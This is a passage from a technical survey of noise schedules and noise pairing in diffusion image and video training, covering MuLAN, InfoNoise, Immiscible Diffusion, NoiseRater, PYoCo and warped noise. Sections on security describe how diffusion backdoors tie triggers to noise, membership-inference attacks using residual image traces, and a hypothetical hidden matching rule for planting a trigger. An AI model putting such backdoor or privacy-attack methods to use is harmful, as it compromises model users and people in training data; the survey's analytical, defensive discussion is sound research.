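cost of image x_0 ≤ E[cost of denoising given z] + KL( q(z | x_0) ‖ p(z) )

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's choice of z departs from a random draw. It penalizes the encoder for storing information about the image in z. The encoder could store little there anyway, because a list of this kind can hold at most about 41 bits, while the models below need roughly 8,000 bits for a whole CIFAR10 image.

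### What MuLAN gained

Sahoo and colleagues compared MuLAN with VDM on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, using the same denoising architecture and settings:

| Data | Model | Training steps | Bound (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | VDM | 10 million | 2.65 | 23.91 |
| CIFAR10 | MuLAN | 2 million | 2.65 | 18.54 |
| CIFAR10 | MuLAN | 10 million | 2.60 | 17.62 |
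| ImageNet | VDM | 2 million | 3.72 | 14.26 |
| ImageNet | MuLAN | 1 million | 3.72 | 15.00 |
| ImageNet | MuLAN | 2 million | 3.71 | 13.19 |

The faster training is the more impressive result. MuLAN matched VDM with a fifth as many training steps on CIFAR10 and half as many on ImageNet, although its encoder made each step slightly slower. The researchers report that training on CIFAR10 with four graphics processors took 10 days for MuLAN and 30 for VDM, but at the speeds they give, VDM's ten million steps would take closer to 45 days.

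With equal training, the improvement in likelihood is small. On CIFAR10 it is 0.05 bits per dimension, which would shorten an image file of about 1,020 bytes, the size VDM could achieve, by about 19 bytes. The paper's main results are lower, at 2.55 for CIFAR10 and 3.67 for ImageNet, but they come from a different estimate of the likelihood and from a network that predicts a velocity instead of the noise. The paper compares them with VDM's bounds, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The bounds for the velocity-predicting version of MuLAN are 2.59 and 3.71.

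The FID scores are weak evidence of what a well-tuned model could do. Ho and colleagues had reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR10 three years earlier. Sahoo and colleagues did not aim for picture quality and left out common techniques for improving it, such as averaging the network's weights during training.

Shorter runs on CIFAR10 showed that the parts of MuLAN work only in combination. Without the latent variable, the schedule varied by pixel but not by image, and the results were about the same as VDM's. A schedule that varied by image but not by pixel started out worse than VDM. When the researchers replaced a trained MuLAN model's schedule with a plain one, the bound went back to 2.65. This supports the claim that the route matters, but it isn't a clean test because the denoiser had been trained on the schedule they removed.

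The learned schedules varied less between images than the researchers expected and showed no pattern that a person could interpret, even on artificial datasets with only fine detail, only coarse detail or masked regions. If the schedules work by avoiding one network's weak points, they may not correspond to anything visible in the images.

### InfoNoise: training where uncertainty falls fastest

*Noise Scheduling as Information-Guided Allocation in Diffusion Training* (Raya, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, InfoNoise, which goes back to one noise level for the whole image and changes only how often training samples each level. It focuses training on the range of noise levels where uncertainty about the clean image falls fastest.

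The pixel from the earlier examples is 0.8 or −0.4 with equal probability, so without any observation there is one bit of uncertainty about its value. Observing it with added noise of standard deviation 1.2 leaves about 0.84 bits. A standard deviation of 0.6 leaves 0.51 bits, 0.3 leaves 0.09, and 0.15 leaves almost none. Three quarters of the original uncertainty therefore disappears as the noise falls from 1.2 to 0.3. The network makes its largest errors above this range, but it can do little to reduce them, and below this range the pixel's value is already clear.

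To find this range for real data, Raya and colleagues use a known identity between information and squared error. For an image with added noise of standard deviation σ,

dH/dσ = mmse(σ) / σ³

where H is the remaining uncertainty and mmse is the squared error of an ideal denoiser. No one knows the ideal error in advance, so InfoNoise substitutes the errors that the network is making anyway. It keeps a running average for each noise level, divides by σ³, and every so often rebuilds the distribution from which training draws its noise levels. It also divides by the weight that the loss already gives each level, to avoid counting it twice. The formula becomes unstable near zero noise, and the method damps it there.

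The savings depended on the data:

| Data | Best fixed schedule | InfoNoise | Training speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white FashionMNIST | 0.80 | 0.69 | 3.0× |
| Digitized CIFAR10 | 9.90 | 3.10 | 3.0× |
| Text (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 2.06× |
| DNA sequences | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2.0× |
| Ordinary CIFAR10 | 2.04 | 1.98 | 1.4× |
| Faces, 64 × 64 (FFHQ) | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.0× |

The image scores are FIDs, the DNA score is a similar distance, and the text score measures resemblance to human writing. The speed-up is how much less training InfoNoise needed to reach the competing method's final quality.

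InfoNoise helped most on data unlike the ordinary images for which researchers had tuned the older schedules. A pixel that can only be black or white, for instance, stays recognizable under noise that would blur neighbouring shades of grey, so the useful noise levels are higher. For standard image sets, researchers had already found roughly the right range through years of trial and error. When Raya and colleagues manually shifted a popular image schedule towards InfoNoise's range in their DNA experiments, training became faster and the results improved, which supports this explanation.

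Raya and colleagues did not always compare InfoNoise with the strongest competing methods. For text and digitized CIFAR10, they compared it with only two fixed schedules and no adaptive one. On MNIST, an older adaptive method that follows the size of the weighted error did slightly better than InfoNoise, scoring 0.39 to InfoNoise's 0.41. They did not test high-resolution images, the main commercial use of diffusion models.

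*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) describes a similar method for language called LangFlow, which fits a curve to the remaining uncertainty about the words and uses the curve's slope to choose noise levels for both training and generation.

### Constant Rate Scheduling

*Constant Rate Scheduling* (Okada, Doi and colleagues, 2024) is based on a similar intuition. Its schedule changes the noise level more slowly where the distribution of noisy images is changing faster, so that every step covers the same amount of change. The user chooses how to measure that change. The default for training is how much the network's estimate of the clean image shifts when the noise level changes slightly. Another option is the FID between images at neighbouring noise levels.

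Unlike InfoNoise, the method can also set the schedule for generation, which gave most of its benefit. On 256 × 256 photographs of horses, the linear schedule gave an FID of 2.90. Changing only the training schedule improved it to 2.73, and tuning the generation schedule as well improved it to 2.03. But an existing hand-designed generation schedule reached 2.09 with the same trained model.

Constant Rate Scheduling also needs extra runs of the network, which lengthened training on the horse photographs from 170 to 215 hours, whereas InfoNoise reuses errors that training has already computed. Okada and colleagues do not prove that a constant rate of change gives better pictures.

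Neither paper compares the two methods directly, and a method's ranking in one experiment is a poor guide to its ranking in another. For example, the older adaptive method did well in Raya and colleagues' image tests but scored 3.82 on the horse photographs, clearly worse than the plain linear schedule.

### What a schedule means for security

An ordinary noise schedule cannot create a backdoor on its own, because it sets only the amount of noise and does not link any pattern in that noise to a target.

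Changing the noise schedule does not prevent backdoor attacks either, because an attacker who controls training controls both the noise schedule and the trigger schedule. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes backdoor training with these two schedules. According to Truong and colleagues, BadDiffusion derives the trigger's strength from the noise schedule, while TrojDiff gives the trigger its own schedule.

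Defences may be more sensitive to the choice of schedule. *PureDiffusion* (2024), for example, recovers triggers by working back through the generation steps, and its experiments used the linear schedule with 1,000 steps. A defender whose model has a different schedule can't assume that the same success rates apply. A test of MuLAN would also need to vary z as well as the starting noise, because the denoiser takes both z and the noisy image as inputs. There appears to be no published test of a learned or adaptive schedule against backdoors.

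The better-documented risk is to privacy. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) found that common schedules leave a trace of the image even at the noisiest step, and that models learn to use it. Someone who starts generation from noise containing a trace of an image can get a closer copy if the model was trained on that image than if it wasn't. This helps reveal who or what is in the training data. The earlier *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) found that similar attacks worked best at intermediate noise levels.

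MuLAN's noise schedule ends at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.0067, at which the image keeps 8 per cent of its original strength, compared with 0.6 per cent for the linear schedule of 2020. Sahoo and colleagues fixed this final ratio by hand, so it has little to do with what MuLAN learns. A developer worried about privacy could lower it to leave less of a trace of the image.

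## Matching noise to images: Immiscible Diffusion

Images are normally paired with noise at random during training, whatever the schedule. *Immiscible Diffusion* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced part of that randomness with a rule that gives each image a noise array close to it. With this rule, one kind of image generator needed only about a third as much training. The name refers to liquids such as oil and water, which can share a container without mixing.

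### The assignment rule

A training program handles images in batches, often a few hundred at a time. It draws one noise array for each image as usual, but before adding the noise it reorders the arrays to make this total as small as possible:

Σ_i ‖x_i − ε_π(i)‖

Here x_i is the i-th clean image in the batch, π is an ordering of the noise arrays that assigns exactly one to each image, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance, with each pixel value as a coordinate. The rest of training and the generation procedure are unchanged.

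Finding the best ordering takes one line of code with the Python library SciPy. The computation can grow with the cube of the batch size, so Li and colleagues compared the arrays in 16-bit precision to save time. A batch of 256 took 6.7 milliseconds and a batch of 1,024 took 22.8 milliseconds.

Matching brings images only slightly closer to their noise. The average distance fell by 1.9 per cent in batches of 128 and 2.4 per cent in batches of 1,024. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions nearly all noise arrays are about equally far from it. If the pixel values average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for instance, the distance is about 62 and typically varies by less than 1. A fall of 2 per cent is therefore small compared with the total distance but large compared with the variation between noise arrays.

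### Two images and two draws

The effect is easier to see with one-pixel images. Suppose the training set has two images, −1 and +1, and every batch contains both. The program draws two standard Gaussian values, and assigning the larger one to +1 always minimizes the total distance.

The larger of two such draws averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the noise paired with +1 has a mean of 0.56 instead of 0, and the noise paired with −1 has a mean of −0.56. Over both images, the noise is still standard Gaussian, because the program uses both draws and only decides which image each is paired with. Generation can therefore still start from ordinary noise.

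However, the noise now carries information about the image. A draw ε is paired with the +1 image whenever the other draw is smaller, which happens with probability Φ(ε), the area under the bell curve to the left of ε. A draw of 1 is therefore paired with the +1 image 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under random pairing. Deng and colleagues are referring to this link when they describe the method as a case of learnable noise.

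The information matters most at the noisiest step, where the network's input is almost pure noise. With random pairing, the network's best prediction of the image is the training-set average, which is 0 here, regardless of the noise. With sorted pairing, the best prediction is 2Φ(ε) − 1, or 0.68 when the noise ε is 1. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in real models. An ordinary model's first estimate from pure noise showed nothing recognizable, while a model trained with matched noise produced the rough outline of a horse.

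Larger batches strengthen the link. If a batch contained very many copies of both images, nearly all the positive noise would go to +1 and nearly all the negative noise to −1, and the mean for +1 would rise to about 0.80. *Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching* (Boïté, Delon and Nadjahi, 2026) proves that batch matching approaches the best possible pairing as batches grow.

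### How much faster training became

The largest gains came from consistency models, which are trained to turn noise into an image in one step or a few. On CIFAR10, Li and colleagues counted the training steps needed to reach a given FID:

| FID | Random pairing | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 290,000 | 110,000 |
| 11 | 450,000 | 140,000 |
| 10 | More than 800,000 | 190,000 |

The paper describes this as training about three times faster. The speed-up was much smaller on other datasets, at 1.3 times for CelebA (celebrity faces) and 1.2 times for a reduced version of ImageNet.

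Models that generate in many steps gained less from matching. With DDIM on CIFAR10, matching improved the FID from 10.03 to 7.46 when generation took 20 steps, but only from 3.82 to 3.67 when it took 1,000. This fits the two-image example, since a model that generates in few steps depends heavily on its first estimates, and matching improves those. Matching barely changed Stable Diffusion's FID when the model trained without labels on a tenth of ImageNet, but improved it from 17.92 to 16.43 when the model trained with class names on the full set.

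Matching shortens the path from noise to image and gives each image its own region of noise. To find out which matters more, Li and colleagues chose the pairs using a reversed copy of each noise array, but then added the original array to the image. Each image still received noise from a limited region, but that region was no longer close to the image. By the end of training, the results were almost as good as with ordinary matching, so **the noise does not have to resemble the image, as long as the link between them is consistent**.

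### Choosing the nearest of several draws

In the follow-up, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Immiscible Diffusion*, dropped the assignment problem. Their simpler method draws k noise arrays for each image and keeps the nearest. This takes 0.2 milliseconds for a batch of 256, about a thirtieth of the time that assignment needs, and often works better:

| Model (CIFAR10) | Random pairing | Assignment | Nearest of k |
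|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 50 steps | 6.63 | 5.14 | 4.45 |
| Flow matching | 4.92 | 5.02 | 3.56 |
| Consistency model | 10.22 | 8.54 | 9.16 |

These are final FIDs. Ordinary models needed up to about four times as many training steps to match the improved ones' quality. The best k was 4 or 8 on CIFAR10 and 64 for Stable Diffusion on ImageNet.

The drawback is that the overall noise is no longer exactly Gaussian, because the program discards the draws it doesn't choose. Li and colleagues consider the change negligible. They estimated how far 50,000 selected arrays departed from a Gaussian distribution and got 48.60, against 48.25 for unselected arrays. Since the true figure for unselected arrays is zero, most of both numbers must be estimation error, so the test provides little evidence about subtler changes.

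A model that never sees an image paired with distant noise might also produce less varied pictures. Li and colleagues reply that ordinary models already tie each starting noise to a particular picture. When they mixed 20 per cent new noise into an ordinary model's starting noise, the picture hardly changed. The argument is reasonable, but their main numerical check was CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, not how varied the pictures are.

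### Tests by other groups

Other researchers call this kind of matching optimal transport, after the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Two groups proposed it for flow matching in 2023, using squared distances. Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings*, note that most developers still pair noise and images at random. Photoroom's *We’re open-sourcing our text-to-image model and the process behind it* does list Immiscible Diffusion among the techniques the company tried.

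Klein and colleagues suspected that the batches in earlier experiments, typically 256 images, were too small. They used a faster approximate method to match between 2,048 and about 2 million noise arrays at a time, and found that flow models benefited greatly from the largest groups.

Chen and Levine (2026), in *Scaling Online Optimal Transport Minibatches for Flow Matching*, reached a similar conclusion, with more modest gains. On CIFAR-100, matching 8,192 arrays at a time instead of 128 improved the FID from 7.89 to 7.25. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, going from 128 to 10,240 improved it from 13.26 to 12.94, and matching took less than a tenth of the time of each training step. The image experiments did not include a model trained with random pairing, so they support using larger groups but do not show how much matching itself helps.

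Chen and Levine also proved that the best possible pairing makes training steadier than random pairing does. Each training update is an estimate from a random sample, and these estimates vary less when fewer images could have produced the same noisy input. The proof assumes that the network already makes ideal predictions, so it does not directly explain faster progress early in training.

A low training loss can be misleading with matched noise, as it can with patterned random numbers. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on matched noise had a low loss on matched noise but a high loss on independent noise.

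### When the model is told what to draw

Matching can go wrong when a generator responds to a prompt, as most commercial ones do. Suppose the network in the two-image example also receives a label, "dark" for −1 or "bright" for +1. The training noise is still standard Gaussian overall, but it is skewed for each label. In training, the label "bright" comes with noise below −1 only 2.5 per cent of the time, because both draws would have to be that low. In generation, the user picks the label and the program draws the noise separately, so "bright" comes with noise that low 16 per cent of the time.

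If each label had only one image, the network could ignore the noise. But a real class contains many images, and the network needs the noise to choose among them. It then has to work with noise it rarely or never saw with that label.

Cheng and Schwing (2025), in *The Curse of Conditions*, identified this problem and proposed a remedy called C²OT. For class labels, the program matches noise only among images of the same class, so each class as a whole receives ordinary Gaussian noise. In the two-image example, each class has only one image, so there would be nothing left to rearrange. Text prompts are harder because hardly any two are identical. For these, C²OT adds a penalty to the distance:

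w · (1 − cosine similarity of the two prompts)

The program calculates the similarity from numerical representations of the prompts. A weight w of zero gives ordinary matching, while a very large one prevents any exchange between different prompts, which brings back random pairing. The program adjusts w automatically. Because this weighting leaves fewer possible exchanges, the program also matches larger groups, of 640 images on CIFAR10 and 6,400 on ImageNet. Spare processors do the matching in advance, so training takes no longer.

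Cheng and Schwing compared the three kinds of pairing by FID:

| Data and generation steps | Random | Ordinary matching | C²OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2 steps | 105.5 | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| CIFAR10, 10 steps | 10.5 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR10, about 125 steps | 2.92 | 4.14 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet 256 × 256, 5 steps | 31.7 | 46.5 | 30.6 |
| ImageNet 256 × 256, about 125 steps | 3.48 | 7.18 | 3.29 |

Ordinary matching helps when generation uses very few steps but does harm when it uses enough to produce good pictures. It also made CIFAR10 pictures match the requested class less well, as measured by a separate classifier. C²OT removes the harm, but it is only slightly better than random pairing when generation uses many steps.

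These results are hard to reconcile with the improvement that Li and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion with class names as prompts. Cheng and Schwing used a different network and used captions as prompts. Li and colleagues also stopped after only 20,000 training steps, when faster early progress could have outweighed the skew. Settling the question would require a direct comparison over a full training run.

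### NoiseRater: learning which noise to use

One noise array may be preferable to another for reasons other than distance. In *NoiseRater*, Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the rater, to score how useful each array is for training. Its inputs are the noise, the clean image, the step and the class label.

Nobody knows the right scores in advance, so the rater learns them through a two-level optimization. At the inner level, the program draws four noise arrays for each image and converts their scores s_1 to s_4 into weights:

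w_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.48, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17. The diffusion model then takes five training steps in which each array's squared error is multiplied by its weight. At the outer level, the program measures the updated model's error on a set-aside group of images. It works back through the five steps to calculate how different scores would have changed that error, and adjusts the rater accordingly. An array gets a high score if training on it also improves predictions on the set-aside images.

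After 2,000 rounds, the researchers froze the rater. For each image, the program then drew four arrays and trained only on the one the rater scored highest.

They tested this on a small image generator that had already trained for 400,000 steps on ImageNet. After another 80,000 steps, the FIDs were:

| Choice among four arrays | FID |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 59.97 |
| Largest values overall | 60.82 |
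| Random (ordinary training) | 61.69 |
| Smallest values overall | 63.31 |
| Lowest score | 64.43 |

The difference is small but reliable. Over three repeat runs, the average was 59.96 with the rater and 61.67 without it, and individual runs varied by only a few hundredths. Most of the benefit remained when Zhao and colleagues combined the rater with methods that change how much training each noise level receives.

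The rater relies mainly on the step. When the researchers retrained it without the image, it kept 1.40 points of its 1.72-point advantage, but without the step it kept only 0.29. NoiseRater is therefore mostly not an improved version of Immiscible Diffusion, which depends entirely on the match between noise and image.

Whether the rater saves computing depends on how long it takes to train. With a rater that needed less computing to train (11.6 processor-hours), a single run matched ordinary training that had used the same total computing time. Cutting the inner level from five steps to one reduced the rater's training time to 3.1 hours. The whole run then reached an FID of 60.18 in 22.5 hours, 27 per cent less than the 30.8 hours ordinary training took to reach 60.19, though this result also comes from one run. A rater trained on the small generator improved a medium-sized generator's FID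 from 48.65 to 47.80, but by the end of training it made no difference to a large one.

Selection also reduced variety. Recall, which estimates how much of the range of real images a model can produce, fell from 0.232 to 0.207. Choosing from eight arrays instead of four lowered recall further, to 0.191, and made the FID worse. Training on all four arrays with their weights gave a better FID of 59.42 and lost less variety, but each step required four passes through the diffusion model.

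As with nearest-of-k selection, the chosen noise is not quite Gaussian, but generation still starts from Gaussian noise. The mismatch was slight, as the model's prediction error on ordinary noise was about 0.09 per cent higher than that of a model trained normally for the same number of steps.

### Could matching plant a backdoor?

Matching links particular images to particular noise, which a backdoor also has to do. But matching is a much weaker tool than shifting the mean of the noise directly, as BadDiffusion does, because it can only choose among Gaussian draws. Zhao and colleagues show that choosing from four draws can make any kind of noise at most four times as common as usual.

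Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any fixed pattern, and the best match among 256 draws is typically shifted about 2.8 towards that pattern. Adding 0.5 to every value of a CIFAR10-sized array shifts the noise by about 28, and choosing among ordinary draws would practically never produce a shift that large.

A malicious matching rule could still pair a target image with the noise samples that most resemble a secret pattern, and an attacker could later exaggerate that pattern in the starting noise. The experiment with reversed noise suggests that a network can learn such an arbitrary link. It is unknown whether the network would respond to the exaggerated pattern, because none of the studies of matching tested this. If the rule assigned noise to images within a batch, inspecting the noise alone would not reveal the rule.

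## Shared noise across video frames: PYoCo

Video diffusion training usually adds independent noise to each frame. PYoCo (short for "Preserve Your Own Correlation") instead gives the frames of a clip partly the same noise. Unlike Immiscible Diffusion, which links noise to images, PYoCo links the noise in each frame only to the noise in other frames, using the same rule for every video.

### From an image model to a video model

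Training a video model from scratch is expensive, and captioned videos are much scarcer than captioned images. Ge, Nah and colleagues (2023) had about 1.2 billion captioned images but only 22.5 million captioned videos for the largest model in *Preserve Your Own Correlation*. They therefore started with a trained image model, added layers that connect the frames, and continued training on images and videos together. Other groups had already done this, but they gave each frame independent noise, as if it were a separate picture.

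Ge and colleagues tested whether using independent noise for each frame fits what an image model has learned. If generation adds no fresh noise along the way, it can be run backwards from an image to the starting noise that would produce it. The researchers did this for individual frames of real videos and compared the resulting noise arrays by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical arrays and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.206 between frames from the same video and 0.001 between frames from different videos.

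In an image model, similar pictures come from somewhat similar noise. If each video frame gets independent noise, the model must make similar frames from unrelated noise, and Ge and colleagues argue that this causes it to lose part of what it had learned.

### Two ways to share the noise

PYoCo comes in two versions. In mixed noise, every frame combines one shared array z with a new array z_i of its own:

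ε_i = (α z + z_i) / √(1 + α²)

In progressive noise, each frame after the first combines the previous frame's noise with a new array:

ε_1 = z_1, then ε_i = (α ε_{i−1} + z_i) / √(1 + α²)

All the z arrays are independent and standard Gaussian. The number α sets how much noise the frames share. At α = 0 the noise is independent across frames, and as α grows without limit the noise approaches being the same in every frame.

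Each frame's noise is still standard Gaussian in both versions. A sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, and the variances add. In mixed noise, α z has variance α² and z_i has variance 1, so dividing the sum by √(1 + α²) brings the variance back to 1. The same calculation works for progressive noise, because the previous frame's noise already has variance 1. Pixels within a frame also stay independent. A statistical test on one frame at a time would therefore find nothing unusual.

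For example, if α = 1 and a pixel has a shared value of 0.6 and new values of −1 and 0.8 in two frames, the mixed noise is −0.28 in the first frame and 0.99 in the second. The shared part cancels when these are subtracted, leaving a difference of 1.27, compared with 1.8 between the two new values.

PYoCo adds noise of standard deviation σ to the video without shrinking the video first, so a noisy frame is x_i + σ ε_i. If the noise in two frames has correlation c, the noise in their difference has variance

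2σ²(1 − c)

as Deng and colleagues point out in their discussion of the method. For a clip of 16 frames, the formulas give:

| Noise | Correlation, neighbouring frames | Correlation, first and last frames | Noise variance in the difference, neighbouring frames | Noise variance in the difference, first and last frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | σ² | σ² |
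| Mixed, α = 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4σ² | 0.4σ² |
| Progressive, α = 2 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.21σ² | 1.62σ² |

### What the network can see

Suppose a patch of 100 pixels darkens from 0.8 to 0.7 between two frames, and σ is 0.5. The network can average the difference between the frames over the patch. If the frames have independent noise, the averaged difference still has noise with a standard deviation of 0.071, so the true change of 0.1 is 1.4 times the noise. With mixed noise, it is 2 times the noise at α = 1 and 3.2 times at α = 2. Motion consists of such changes, so mixed noise gives the new layers that connect the frames a clearer signal to learn from.

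Sharing noise has the opposite effect on anything that stays still. If a scene doesn't move for 16 frames, averaging the frames cuts the variance of independent noise to a sixteenth, or 0.06σ². A network trained on independent noise can therefore remove much of it by averaging frames, without learning much about what images look like. With mixed noise at α = 1, averaging doesn't reduce the shared half, so the variance is still 0.53σ². Averaging is then much less effective, which may help preserve what the image model learned.

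### The UCF-101 comparison

Ge and colleagues tested the method on UCF-101, a set of 13,320 short videos of human actions, by generating clips of 16 frames at 64 × 64 pixels. They measured FVD for the clips and FID for the individual frames:

| Model | FVD | Frame FID |
|---|---|---|
| Image model before video training | – | 30.05 |
| Video model trained from scratch | 903.37 | 124.75 |
| Fine-tuned with independent noise | 566.67 | 56.43 |
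| Fine-tuned with mixed noise | 337.40 | 31.57 |
| Fine-tuned with progressive noise | 339.67 | 31.88 |

The frame FID is the most informative result. Fine-tuning with independent noise made individual frames much worse than the image model's images, and correlated noise prevented nearly all of that decline.

The researchers also tried values of α from 0 to infinity on their smallest model, with three runs for each value. Mixed noise worked best at α = 1 and progressive noise at α = 2. At α = 0, the model repeated itself and put black borders on almost every video. At α = 10, it had trouble with motion, and at α = ∞, where every frame gets identical noise, it produced frozen videos.

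The two best settings produce similar noise correlations between frames. Averaged over all pairs of frames in a 16-frame clip, the correlation is 0.57 for progressive noise at α = 2 and 0.5 for mixed noise at α = 1. Both are more than twice the 0.206 that Ge and colleagues found by running an image model backwards. They measured it on a different model, but the gap suggests that copying the image model's own correlation does not fully explain why these settings work best.

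The comparison shows that correlated noise helped, but not why. Changing α affects several things at once: how well the noise suits the image model, how visible motion is, and how much noise is left after averaging frames. The paper describes only one distribution of noise levels, so independent noise might have done better at higher levels. Deng and colleagues propose that clearer motion makes the new layers easier to train, and that training therefore does less damage to the layers inherited from the image model. They acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate this effect.

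Every model with correlated noise in the table also began as an image model. Evidence from weather forecasting suggests that starting from an image model isn't essential. In *NowcastDiT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model from scratch to predict sequences of radar images of rain. They tried noise similar to PYoCo's progressive noise at several strengths. Every strength gave more accurate forecasts than independent noise, and a moderate one worked best. *Elucidated Rolling Diffusion Models for Probabilistic Forecasting of Complex Dynamics* (2025) also reports better forecasts of simulated fluids with progressive noise at α = 1.

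Ge and colleagues then trained a large text-to-video model with progressive noise at α = 2. The model had an FVD of 355.19 on UCF-101 without training on that dataset, compared with 367.23 for the best earlier system. This is weak evidence about the effect of the noise, because the systems also differed in their data, size and design.

### Why generation needs the same kind of noise

If a model trained on mixed noise with α = 2 starts generating from independent noise, the noise in the difference between two frames has five times the variance it had in training. Differences this large usually came from the video itself during training, so the model is likely to treat the excess as flicker or motion. The starting noise therefore needs the same correlation as the training noise, and so does any fresh noise the sampler adds at each step.

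In Xu and colleagues' forecasting model, for example, the correlation in the training noise is strongest at the noisiest step and fades to zero as the images become clean. At each generation step, the program estimates the remaining noise, removes its correlation and adds the weaker correlation used at the next step.

The noise correlation used during generation need not exactly match the one used in training. *Motion-Adaptive Temporal Attention for Lightweight Video Generation with Stable Diffusion* (2026) describes a model trained with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring frames, which is progressive noise at α = 0.75. Its developers vary the correlation during generation to balance a steadier scene against more movement.

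Whoever publishes such a model has to publish the noise rule along with the weights.

### Noise that follows the motion

PYoCo shares noise between pixels at the same position in each frame, so when a person walks across the picture, the shared noise doesn't move with them. *How I Warped Your Noise* (Chang, Tang et al., 2024) shows that when image models process video frame by frame with the same noise in every frame, textures such as the weave of a shirt seem stuck to the screen while the person moves.

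The obvious remedy is to move the noise with the objects, but ordinary methods of moving an image reduce the noise's variance. If an object moves half a pixel, the standard method averages two neighbouring values. The average of two independent Gaussian values has a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, and the model produces blurry pictures from this weaker noise.

Chang and colleagues treat each noise value as the sum of many smaller values spread over the pixel's area. To move the noise, they find the small values under each pixel after the movement, add them and rescale the total to a variance of 1. Each small value counts towards at most one pixel, so neighbouring pixels stay independent.

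They tested the method on a task that turns simple computer renderings of a bedroom into realistic video. The warping error measures how much the picture changes once the known motion has been allowed for:

| Noise | Warping error (thousandths) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.00 | 74.75 |
| Identical in every frame | 4.35 | 93.56 |
| PYoCo, mixed | 7.26 | 81.60 |
| PYoCo, progressive | 4.90 | 84.63 |
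| Moved by averaging neighbours | 3.15 | 143.24 |
| Moved by Chang and colleagues' method | 2.50 | 92.63 |

The new method gave the steadiest video, but its individual frames were less realistic than those made with independent noise. The comparison is not a fair test of PYoCo, because Ge and colleagues designed it for training, and these image models had not trained on any correlated noise.

Moving the noise does not guarantee that the picture moves with it. *Warped Diffusion* (2024) reports that, even with Chang and colleagues' noise, an image model filling in missing parts of a picture gave inconsistent results as the picture shifted. The paper adds a correction during generation that pushes the output to shift with the input. Chang and colleagues also found little benefit from their noise in latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed version of the picture and then decode it.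 The noise in these models is too coarse to carry fine movements.

Training a model on moving noise is another way to make its output follow the noise. *EquiVDM* (Liu and Vahdat, 2025) shows that the standard training loss then encourages the model to shift its output whenever the input video and the noise shift.

In *Go-with-the-Flow*, Burgert, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to CogVideoX, a latent video model. They measured the motion in about 4 million training videos, moved the noise to match, and changed nothing else in the training program. Their method of moving noise runs about 26 times faster than Chang and colleagues', which made training on this scale practical.

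During training, they also blended the moved noise Q with independent noise ζ:

Q′ = [(1 − γ) Q + γ ζ] / √((1 − γ)² + γ²)

The program picks γ at random between 0 and 1 for each example, so the model learns to work with every strength of the motion signal. A user can choose how closely the new video follows a given motion. In one test, the model received a real video's first frame, caption and motion. The generated objects followed the real ones much more closely than the original CogVideoX's did, with an overlap score for their positions rising from 0.52 to 0.74 at γ = 0.5. FVD improved from 1,360 to 1,210, while frame FID got slightly worse, from 76.6 to 78.6. At γ = 0.9, where the noise is almost independent, the overlap fell to 0.50.

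Unlike PYoCo's noise, this noise carries information about the training video, because the program computes it from that video. The model learns to use this information as an instruction. *Tabula Rasa* (2026) gives an example in which the starting noise came from a sphere seen by a rotating camera, but the prompt was for cubes and chickens. The model generated cubes and chickens that moved like the sphere.

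*SyncVid* (Zanjani, Karnewar and colleagues, 2026) attaches noise to points in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a scene, so that videos from several virtual cameras start from matching noise. Projecting the points onto each camera's image makes the noise in neighbouring pixels too similar. The underlying video model was trained on independent noise, and light fine-tuning might not overcome the mismatch, so *SyncVid* adds a step that makes the pixels' noise nearly independent again.

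### A separate noise level for every frame

*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) keeps the noise values independent but chooses a random noise level for each frame. MuLAN similarly varies the noise level between pixels, but it learns the levels.

Chen and colleagues treat noise as a partial mask that hides more of a frame as the noise increases, from nothing at zero noise to the whole frame at pure noise. A model trained with a random noise level on each frame learns to restore any frame from what is visible in the others. It can finish the next frame while later ones are still noisy, and continue a video for as long as the user wants.

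Long generated videos usually go wrong because small errors build up. A model trained only on perfect earlier frames treats its own flawed frames as if they were correct, so their errors carry over into each new frame. Diffusion Forcing labels the finished frames as slightly noisy, which makes the model rely on them a little less. On videos of the game Minecraft and of a simulated maze, the model stayed stable for about 1,000 frames, far beyond the length of its training clips. A model trained on perfect earlier frames and one that used the same noise level in every frame both broke down quickly.

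The evidence for video is mainly sample clips from a small network, and Chen and colleagues did not test how the method scales. Others have since worked on the problem. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) cites the methods Self Forcing, Rolling Forcing and Causal Forcing, all from 2025 and 2026.

### What newer video models use

Correlated noise has not become the standard. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) describes recent video generators as flow-matching models that start from standard Gaussian noise, and Xu and colleagues also call independent noise the usual choice for video.

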